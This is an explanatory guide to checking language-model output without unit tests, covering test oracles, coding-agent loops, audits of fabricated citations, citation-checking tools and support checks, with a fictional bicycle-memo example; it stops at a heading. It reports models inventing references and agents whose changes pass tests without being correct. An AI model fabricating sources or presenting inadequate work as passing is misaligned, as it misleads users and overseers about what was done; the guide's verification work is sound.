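# How to check the output of language models where there are no unit tests or version comparison

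## What tests and version comparison give programmers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write program code, market reports, legal briefs and clinical notes, and any of these can contain errors. Programmers catch errors in code with automated tests, which run the code and compare the result with an expected answer, and with version comparison, which lists what changed between two copies of a file. Lawyers, doctors, analysts and historians have little that corresponds to either, so they rely on substitutes such as looking up the sources, recomputing the figures or reading the new draft against the old one. Knowing what tests and version comparison do helps in judging how good these substitutes are.

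### Unit tests and oracles

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code and compares the result with an expected answer. In an example from a book by Google engineers on their working methods, a test sets one account to 150 and another to 20, transfers 100 from the first to the second, and checks that the balances are now 50 and 120. A second test attempts the same transfer from an account that holds only 50 and checks that neither balance has changed.

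Somebody had to know that 50 and 120 were the right balances. Whatever a tester uses to determine the right answer is called a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where the answer comes from, such as a written specification or an older version of the same program. Some faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without either because they are faults in any program. When there is no automatic oracle, as is initially the case for most documents, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is right.

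### Diff and version control

A diff lists what someone added, removed or altered between two versions of a file. The diff command from the GNU free-software project compares files line by line. It normally prints nothing if the files are identical. If files that aren't plain text differ, it normally reports only that they do.

Version control software keeps older versions of files so that programmers can compare them with newer ones. Git is the most widely used system. According to Git's *About Version Control*, version control systems let users return one file or a whole project to an earlier state, and see who last modified something and when. These systems can store nearly any type of file.

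### What happens when a model changes code

Suppose the payment program has a bug that makes foreign-currency transfers come out a cent short. A programmer gives the problem to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. The work then follows a loop, which the developer Simon Willison has described in similar terms.

1. The agent edits the code and runs the test suite, the project's whole collection of tests.
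2. A test fails. Its message gives the name of the test, the expected balance of 50.00 and the actual balance of 49.99.
3. The agent reads the message, edits the code again and reruns the suite until every test passes.
4. The programmer reads the diff, which shows every altered line, including any that had nothing to do with currencies.
5. If the change is bad, the programmer restores the old version.

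A test suite has to cover more than the fault being repaired. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with two sets of tests. One set fails before the repair and must pass afterward, which shows that the fault is gone. The other set passes before the repair and must still pass afterward, which shows that the repair broke nothing else that the tests cover.

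Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, says that if the agent has no check it can run, its only signal to stop is that the work "looks done". The user then has to notice every mistake. Users can make the check compulsory with a script that keeps the agent from finishing until the tests pass, although Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the script has blocked it eight times in a row. Claude Code also saves snapshots of files, but these cover only changes made with its editing tools, and Anthropic warns that they do not replace Git.

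Much of the value of unit tests comes from how little time and effort they take to run. It is not unusual for one engineer at Google to trigger thousands of them in a working day. The same code gives the same result each time, and each test covers one small piece of behavior. The result also doesn't depend on how convincing the output looks. If the code returns 49.99 and the test expects a different value, the test will fail even if the model fluently explains why 49.99 is correct.

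### What a passing test leaves open

A passing test shows only that a program works on the cases tested. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that he allowed exceptions when a function has a finite set of inputs, because a tester can then try them all. Testers can't do this for most programs.

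*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 code changes by the thirty top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. All the changes had passed the benchmark's own tests, but the stricter tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret", so twenty-five changes passed even though they didn't convert the password to text. They failed when the password was a number.

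Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject working solutions because they enforce details that the task description never mentioned. Others check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. Google tells its engineers that when a test fails, they should first find out whether the code or the test is wrong.

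Tests also miss problems that nobody wrote a test for. In *The Verification Problem*, Brown describes how two coding agents rebuilt part of one of his products. All the tests passed, but when he clicked through the product as a customer would, he found that a new customer without a subscription could not sign up.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organization METR, four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into an open-source project) reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code and failure to fix the problem at all. The estimate of one half is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of a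 set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it is better evidence that a change can pass the tests without being good enough to use.

### When the test shares the mistake

Models now write tests as well as code, so the same error can appear in both. Rajiv (2026), in *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks*, constructs a small example in which a faulty program reads a file of tags in nested groups and joins each group into a single string. Rajiv compares it with a second program that reads the groups correctly, then deliberately makes the comparison flatten the second program's output too. The two outputs then agree, but both are wrong. An expected result that predates the comparison exposes the error.

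Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how bugs in code affect the tests that models write from it. They had models write tests from both the buggy and repaired versions of 318 pieces of Java code. One function should treat two texts as equal when their characters match, even if the program stores them in different formats. The buggy version returned "not equal" for different formats, and a model that had seen it wrote a test with "not equal" as the expected answer. On average, 3.84% of the tests from buggy code endorsed the bug in this way, against 0.46% of those from repaired code. Only 2.98% of the tests from buggy code caught the bug, against 8.51% of those from repaired code.

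Nobody has the repaired code in advance, so Zhao and colleagues had the models describe what the code should do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The share of tests that caught bugs rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, still well below 8.51%.

A distinction from Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, shows where such tests go wrong. Take a faulty program *f*, a correct program *p* and a test *t*:

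- *t* triggers the fault if output(*f*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*);
- *t* detects the fault if it triggers it and output(*f*, *t*) ≠ oracle(*t*).

A test can use the input that makes a program misbehave and still pass, because the test's expected answer is wrong. When Hamidi and colleagues had models write both code and tests, the tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%. These rates do not describe ordinary bugs, because the researchers kept only faults that were hard to expose, discarding 43,272 of 73,785 as too easy. The models were fairly good at finding an input that revealed a fault but very bad at stating the right answer for it, and the right answer is what a reader checking a document needs most.

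### The questions a document raises

Brown points out that marketing and financial models have no test suite. They also don't crash when something is wrong, which is the one check programmers get without having to write it. A program that calls a nonexistent function will normally stop with an error when it reaches that line, but a legal brief that cites a nonexistent case reads like any other brief.

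In the following example, the shops, researchers, quotation and numbers are all fictional. A chain of bicycle shops asks a model for a two-page market memo on whether to sell electric cargo bikes in Belgium. The memo cites a 2023 study by two transport researchers, Maes and Lindqvist, and quotes a sentence from it: "In most households the cargo bike replaced a second car." It puts the growth in Belgian sales in 2025 at 34% and includes a bar chart of yearly sales from 2021 to 2025. A week later the chain asks for a shorter opening paragraph, and the model returns a complete revised memo.

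No single test could pass or fail this memo. Its reader faces several questions, and each needs a procedure of its own:

- Does the source exist? The model may have made up Maes and Lindqvist's study, title and all.
- Does it say this? The study may be real and contain no such sentence, or the sentence may refer only to families who already owned two cars.
- Where did the number come from? A rise of 34% could be correct for the Netherlands, or for 2022.
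- Does the graph show real data? A model can draw five tidy bars with no sales table behind them.
- What changed? The request concerned one paragraph, but the revised memo may also have a different growth figure on page two.
- Is the whole fit for its purpose? Every item may be accurate while the memo leaves out repair costs, on which the decision depends.

Answering one of these questions well doesn't help with the next. Programmers can see what changed by running a diff, which works on any plain text, but most memos are word-processor files, where a simple diff is of little use. Models also edit Python files more reliably than other documents, so people who work on those other documents have a greater need for checking tools, even though the ones they have are weaker.

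### Checkers and how they err

A person can work through all six questions by hand, but the time this takes usually determines how much of the checking gets done. Some of it can go to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks text, often text written by another model. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a service in which a separate agent grades the result against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and failures go back for rework. The memo itself could have been written by a deep research agent, a system that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations.

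Any checker, human or machine, will miss some errors and raise some false alarms. The detection rate is the share of bad items that a checker flags, such as the 1–2% that Hamidi and colleagues measured for faults in code. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a checker that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

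How much to trust a warning also depends on how common the errors are. If a report has 100 citations, 10 of them to studies that do not exist, a checker that catches 90% of fabricated studies and wrongly flags 10% of real ones would flag 9 of each, so half of its warnings would be false. If only 2 of the 100 were fabricated, it would raise about 12 warnings, about 10 of them false.

Instructions can also raise the false positive rate. Anthropic warns that a reviewing model told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and it advises having the reviewer flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

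## Checking that a cited source exists

A fabricated source is a cited work, case, page or document that does not exist. An existence check tests whether the cited source can be found. It is the closest of all document checks to a unit test, because the answer is normally yes or no and can be checked against large indexes of published work. A separate support check tests whether the source says what the document attributes to it.

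### The lookup procedure

The bicycle shops' market memo cites a 2023 study by Maes and Lindqvist. A person or a program can check that reference in five steps.

1. Extract the reference. If the memo has no reference list, the details have to come from the sentence that mentions the study.
2. Split it into fields: authors, title, year, journal, pages and any identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the article.
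3. Search several indexes for the title. Crossref lists works with DOIs, OpenAlex covers scholarly work more broadly, and Google Scholar also includes theses and grey literature, meaning reports and papers issued outside commercial publishing.
4. Compare the closest title with the cited one, allowing for small differences, then compare the authors, year and journal.
5. Examine by hand whatever found no match. If the memo names a journal, volume and page, the journal's own table of contents shows what it printed there.

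The comparison in step 4 has to be approximate because people shorten and mistype titles. A program can count the words or characters that must change to turn one title into the other, and accept the match if the count is small. No cut-off works for every reference. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real article has a much longer title, which spells out "intellectual disabilities" and includes the transition to early adulthood. A strict program would report this reference as a fake, but one loose enough to accept it would also accept many invented titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

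### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The researchers checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counted as found.

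Their first search used a combined copy of two indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Fakes made up only a small part of the other 4.9%. When the researchers inspected unmatched references by hand, most either pointed to something other than academic work or had a title that the software had extracted badly. Having a language model remove the non-academic references reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%, or roughly 1.7 million references. These steps eliminated more than two-thirds of the original failures, so a single failed search is weak evidence that a source is fabricated.

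Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second rule meant they could accept real works that no index lists, but also any fake that several papers had copied. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them.

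Some real references fail every step. In papers from 2020 to late 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the same procedure left a fairly steady share of references unmatched. The researchers treated that share as the procedure's normal failure rate and counted only the excess as fake. To use made-up numbers, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before ChatGPT and 14 have none now, the estimate would be 4 fakes per 1,000, but the method can't show which 4 of the 14 are fake.

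By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This is a statistical estimate for all the papers together, and the individual references have not been proven fake. The estimate would be too high if real references had also become harder to match after 2022, for instance because the indexes were slow to add recent work. Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of unmatched references, which gives some separate support for the link with language models.

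### The Lancet audit

Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references. Their audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet*, covered 2.47 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, by comparing each citation with the PubMed record for its identifier. Software and a language model then removed mismatches caused by formatting. The researchers searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if they found it in none of the four.

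Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, up to 18 February.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts. They found its precision to be 91%, the share of references it called fabricated that really were. If that rate holds for the whole set, the system wrongly flagged about 360 of the 4,046. The researchers did not measure what share of fabricated references it caught, so the number it missed is unknown.

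The Lancet audit probably missed many fabricated references. In the last quarter of 2025 it found 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references it checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is about twenty times as high. The two methods count different things, but the audit also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. Most of these were websites, books and grey literature, but they could also include invented papers, which have no identifiers of their own. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers or the archive had attached identifiers to some fakes by loose automatic matching, which would explain how the audit found any.

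The same article quotes two critics. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, called the findings serious but said the letter gave too little detail about how the AI system worked and how the researchers dealt with its errors. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gave passing references the same weight as references that a paper's conclusions depend on. He considers inaccurate or biased citations a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

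Flemyng's objection applies more to the exact rates than to the rise, because the same system checked every year's papers. The cause of the rise is less certain. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers named two other possible contributors: changes in which journals the archive includes, and growth in paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

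### Why invented references pass readers

The fabricated references in the Lancet audit had the correct format, a plausible date and a title that fitted the paper's topic, and many named real researchers. In one 2025 article on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the auditors checked were fabricated. Each fake had a title suited to that narrow topic and was credited to real urologists. A surgeon would recognize the names, which makes an unfamiliar title more believable.

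Some of the authors named in invented references don't exist. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in invented references were 22.2% less likely than authors in real ones to match an existing researcher. When they did match, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real references. Invented references thus tend to name well-known people, whom readers expect to see in a reference list.

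According to CIDRAP, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fake references. If a paper has 40 references and one is fake, a reader who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. With two fakes, the chance of finding at least one is about 24%. A spot check can expose a paper whose references are mostly invented, but ruling out even a single fake requires looking up every reference.

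Reviewers rarely check that cited sources exist. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which does not include a systematic check of references. They also traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references were still there after journal editors and peer reviewers had handled the papers.

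Fake citations often come to light when they reach someone who knows the credited author's work. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that a pharmaceutical paper cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, one of the site's founders. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars, including Sarah S. Richardson, about invented citations that involved their work. The credited author can usually settle whether a doubtful reference is real.

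In other cases someone checked the whole reference list. A librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist, and Retraction Watch reported at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. Some fakes are much cruder and use common placeholder names. The commenter who wrote about identifiers searched reference lists for works by both "Doe J" and "Smith J" and reported more than 300 suspicious articles.

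### What automatic checkers catch

Looking up every reference by hand is slow, so several groups have built programs to do it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested such checkers on a set of 2,526 references, some correct and some false. The false ones contain fourteen types of error, which the researchers sort by the effort a person needs to detect them:

- Easy errors take one lookup or none. Examples are a DOI that leads nowhere, a conference that does not exist and a publication date in the future.
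- Medium errors appear when someone compares several fields. Real authors may be joined to an invented title, or a real DOI may belong to a different paper from the one described.
- Hard errors include a title one or two words away from a real one, and a reference that is invented throughout but realistic.

Checking only whether the DOI works caught 21.8% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.7, using only what it had learned in training and no database, caught 90.6% of the false references but wrongly flagged 15.4% of the correct ones. Most models had the most trouble with swapped authors and slightly altered titles, because detecting them requires exact knowledge of the real reference.

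A model without a database can mistake an unfamiliar paper for a fake one. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training ended. A model's rates can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers ran the same test four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the correct references.

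When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database searches per reference, it caught 96.7% of the false references but still flagged 47.8% of the correct ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, and real papers are often missing from some databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from every database or when its details contradict the record. A person should check any reference that is missing from only one database.

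They also tested a two-stage checker. A rule-based program looks up each reference and labels it verified, false or uncertain, and only the uncertain ones go to a language model that can search further. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the detection rate was 0.990 and the false positive rate was 0.037. On another set of references, the false positive rate was 0.058. The researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, and some of its tests mirror the benchmark's error types, so they present these results as an upper limit on what the checker would achieve elsewhere.

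### How many of the warnings are right

These rates look good until one applies them to references that are nearly all real. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of references that are fabricated, the share of warnings that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The arXiv rate of 0.39% means 3.9 fakes in every 1,000 references. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 0.906 × 3.9, or about 3.5 of them. It would also flag 0.154 × 996.1, or about 153 real references. The same sum for the other checkers gives these results:

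| Checker | Fakes flagged per 1,000 references | Real references flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.9 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no database | 3.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 3.8 | 476 |
| Two-stage checker | 3.9 | 37 |

At the arXiv rate of fake citations, about one in 44 warnings from Claude Opus 4.7 would be right, compared with about one in ten from the two-stage checker. These estimates are rough because the benchmark also includes errors such as naming the wrong conference for a real paper, while the arXiv rate counts only titles that do not exist. Still, there is little room left to improve detection. For half the warnings to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%, roughly the share of citations that are fake.

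Fabricated references have been far more common in lists taken straight from a model. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of references were fabricated. If 20% were fabricated, about three in five of Claude Opus 4.7's warnings would be right. The models in those experiments are now old, but the comparison suggests that a checker is more useful on an unedited draft from an unreliable model than on thousands of papers by mostly careful authors. Someone checking a single document can also tolerate a higher rate of false alarms. In a list of 40 references, the two-stage checker would wrongly flag one or two, which take a few minutes to look up.

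The machine learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions with an automatic reference checker and rejected papers without review if they contained references confirmed to be fake. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference reported a significant false positive rate. Because each warning amounts to an accusation against a named author, they advise having a person check the reference before treating it as fake.

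Checkers that anyone can download produce many false alarms as well. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had something wrong. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. CheckIfExist caught 31 and flagged 34 good ones, Hallucinator caught 29 and flagged 28, and HalluCiteChecker caught only 18 but flagged 20. HalRef, a tool for papers in the format of one family of conferences, flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish the two in this sample. The sample is small and comes from three documents. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to trouble extracting references from PDF files and partly to gaps in the databases.

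### What the indexes leave out

No index covers everything that people cite. The big scholarly indexes are strongest on journal articles and conference papers with DOIs. They are weaker on books, non-English journals, newspapers and grey literature, and they do not normally list individual documents in an archive. Some fields also leave titles out of their references, so the checker cannot search by title. In all these cases, a search may fail to find a real source, just as it would a fake one, and the checker has to consult whoever would hold a record of it.

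- For a letter or file in an archive, that is the archive's own catalogue, or an archivist who can look up the shelf mark.
- For a report by a ministry, charity or consultancy, it is the organization that issued it.
- For a work in another language, it is a national library's catalogue, searched under the original title. A model may have translated the title, and the translation will match nothing.
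- For a court decision, it may be a law report that only subscribers can read. Someone without a subscription can ask a law library or the court.

Maes and Lindqvist's study might be a report in Dutch for a regional transport agency, in which case its absence from OpenAlex would be only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If the memo gave a journal, volume and page numbers, and the journal had printed a different article on those pages, the reference would be wrong even if the study existed. Searching Maes and Lindqvist's publication lists could then show whether the model had garbled a real study or invented one. If these checks are inconclusive, the result should be reported as "not found", with a list of the places searched.

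### Dead links and invented addresses

Deep research agents and chatbots with web search mostly cite web pages, which scholarly indexes don't cover. A program can test an address by requesting the page. The server returns a status code, such as 200 if the page is there or 404 if it isn't. A 404 doesn't prove that a model invented the address, because real pages often disappear.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*) use the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish dead links from invented ones. They class a link as invented if the archive has no copy of the page. A copy from any date shows that the page once existed, so they treat the link as dead.

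Across ten models and agents, 5–18% of the cited web addresses did not work, and 3–13% also had no archived copy, which suggests they were invented. Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates, at 18.5% and 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had rates of 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two-thirds of its broken links pointed to pages that had once existed. Every broken address from four other OpenAI models appeared to be invented. All ten systems are at least a year old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

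The test can misjudge real pages. If a real page has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never copied it, the test counts it as invented. Some working sites also refuse requests from programs and return a 403 error. The researchers didn't count these addresses as failures, and when they opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages were there. A person checking an important source should therefore open the link in a browser and, if it fails, search the site for the page's title.

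Rao and colleagues released a small program, urlhealth, that performs both lookups, and let models use it to correct their own answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged. The lower rates show only that more of the final links worked. A model can replace a broken link with a working link to a page unrelated to the claim, and urlhealth would not detect it.

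### Court filings

Lawyers in the United States have had good tools for looking up citations for years. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that takes the user from a citation to the case, if it exists. Since 2024, developers have also been able to check all the citations in a brief at once against more than 18 million in the project's collection. Even so, invented cases have kept reaching the courts since *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023.

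The best count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed. The page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's count as 2,334 on 23 November. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

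New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had logged 117 in the fourth by the time Robert interviewed him. He may still add decisions to the later quarters, but he thinks the decline is real and attributes it largely to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

The same may be happening in science. The Lancet audit ends in February 2026 and the larger audit in August 2025, so neither shows whether the rise continued. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed an item headlined "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*,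 and other articles have already cited some of the invented studies.

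## Checking that a source says what is claimed

A support check starts once someone has found the source and can open it. The source supports a claim if a reader who accepted everything in it would also have to accept the claim. Covering the same subject isn't enough, since Maes and Lindqvist's study could be entirely about cargo bikes in Belgium and contain nothing about second cars. A support check also doesn't show that the claim is true, because the study could contain exactly what the memo attributes to it and be mistaken.

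Citations to real sources that don't support the claim can be as common as citations to invented sources. In March 2026, Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, questioned a prosecutor about a trial court's order in a murder case. By his count, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), the order had at least five citations to cases that don't exist and at least five more to cases that don't support the point made. Checking only whether each case exists would have missed the second group.

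### One claim at a time

A source may support only part of a sentence, so each claim in the sentence needs its own check. Suppose the bicycle shops' memo contains the sentence "Belgian sales rose 34% in 2025 because families were giving up second cars" and cites Maes and Lindqvist's 2023 study.

1. Split the text into claims that can each be true or false alone. This sentence makes two: sales rose 34% in 2025, and the reason was that families were giving up second cars. Qualifying words such as "most" have to stay with their claims.
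2. Match each claim with its citation. A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence.
3. Open the source itself, since a search result or an abstract may omit the relevant part. Programs can't always do this. In one of their experiments, Rao and colleagues found that between 6.6% and 17.0% of cited addresses, mostly at academic publishers, refused automated requests.
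4. Find the passage that bears on the claim and copy it next to the claim, so that a second person can check the judgment without repeating the search.
5. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.

The study's date is enough to rule it out as a source for the sales figure, because a study from 2023 cannot report sales in 2025. Checking the explanation about second cars requires a thorough search of the study. If the study contradicts the explanation, the memo is probably wrong. If the study doesn't address it, the explanation may still be right but needs another source.

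### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarize the results for a whole document with two measures. Definitions vary in detail, but a common version is:

*citation precision* = citations that support at least part of their claim / all citations

*citation recall* = claims fully supported by their cited sources / all claims that need a source

Suppose the memo makes ten claims that need a source. Two have no citation, and the other eight have ten citations between them:

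- Six claims have one citation each. Four of these citations support their claims and two do not.
- One claim has two citations, each of which supports half of it.
- One claim has two citations, one that supports all of it and one that is irrelevant.

Seven of the memo's ten citations support at least part of their claim, so precision is 70%. Six of the ten claims are fully supported, so recall is 60%. A stricter scorer might require each citation to support its entire claim alone. Precision would then fall to 50%, because two of the seven citations each support only half of the same claim. The memo's score therefore depends on the measure used.

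Precision is easy to improve without making the memo any better. Deleting the three useless citations would raise it to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in AI-Q, an open-source deep research agent from Nvidia. On 50 questions, its precision was 87.6% and its recall 64.5%, so most of its citations were useful but more than a third of the claims that needed support lacked it.

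### Quotations, paraphrases and combined sources

Quotations are the easiest claims to check because a program can search the source for the exact words. The program first has to remove differences that don't matter, such as curly quotation marks or words hyphenated at the end of a line. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program has to search for the parts on either side separately. If the words still don't appear in a complete, readable copy of the source, the quotation is wrong.

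In April 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a real decision. That decision concerned a request for an arrest warrant and did not contain the sentence. The judge then searched other cases, in Delaware and elsewhere, and could not find it. *Robo-Counsel* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, reports that the search covered the state and federal cases on Westlaw, a major American legal database.

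A quotation that matches the source can still mislead. For example, a court may be describing an argument that it goes on to reject, so the checker has to read the surrounding text. It is less clear how often models invent quotations from web pages. Rao and colleagues recorded examples but did not measure the rate.

A paraphrase has no fixed wording to search for, so the checker has to find the passage by its meaning, and finding nothing may only mean that the search used the wrong terms. Omitted qualifications are even harder to catch, because the passage is easy to find and seems to support the claim. If Maes and Lindqvist wrote that the cargo bike replaced a second car in most households *that already owned two cars*, the memo's version, without that qualification, would share nearly all its words with the original but greatly overstate how many customers the shops could expect.

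Some claims need several sources. The memo might state that Belgian sales are growing faster than Dutch sales and cite one report for each country, neither of which compares the two. The checker has to find both figures and make sure they cover the same year and the same kind of bicycle before judging the claim. A program that checks the claim against one source at a time will reject it even if it is correct.

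### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested the citations of fourteen models on research questions that required web searches. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It tested whether the link worked, and an LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

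| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked, but the share of claims supported by their sources ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 did best on working links but had one of the lower support rates. A reader who clicked a few links and glanced at the pages would find little wrong with its reports.

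Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on tool calls, the searches and page visits that a model can make before it answers. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

From 2 calls to 150, support scores fell by 61.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" in the paper's summary is the average of these two falls, so it also means percentage points. About a third of GPT-5.4's fall came between 100 and 150 calls, so the overall figure depends heavily on one measurement. The decline up to 100 calls is still large, and scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers attribute the decline to models confusing facts from different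 pages when they have to combine many of them. Longer searches might also lead models to attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

### How much to trust the support figures

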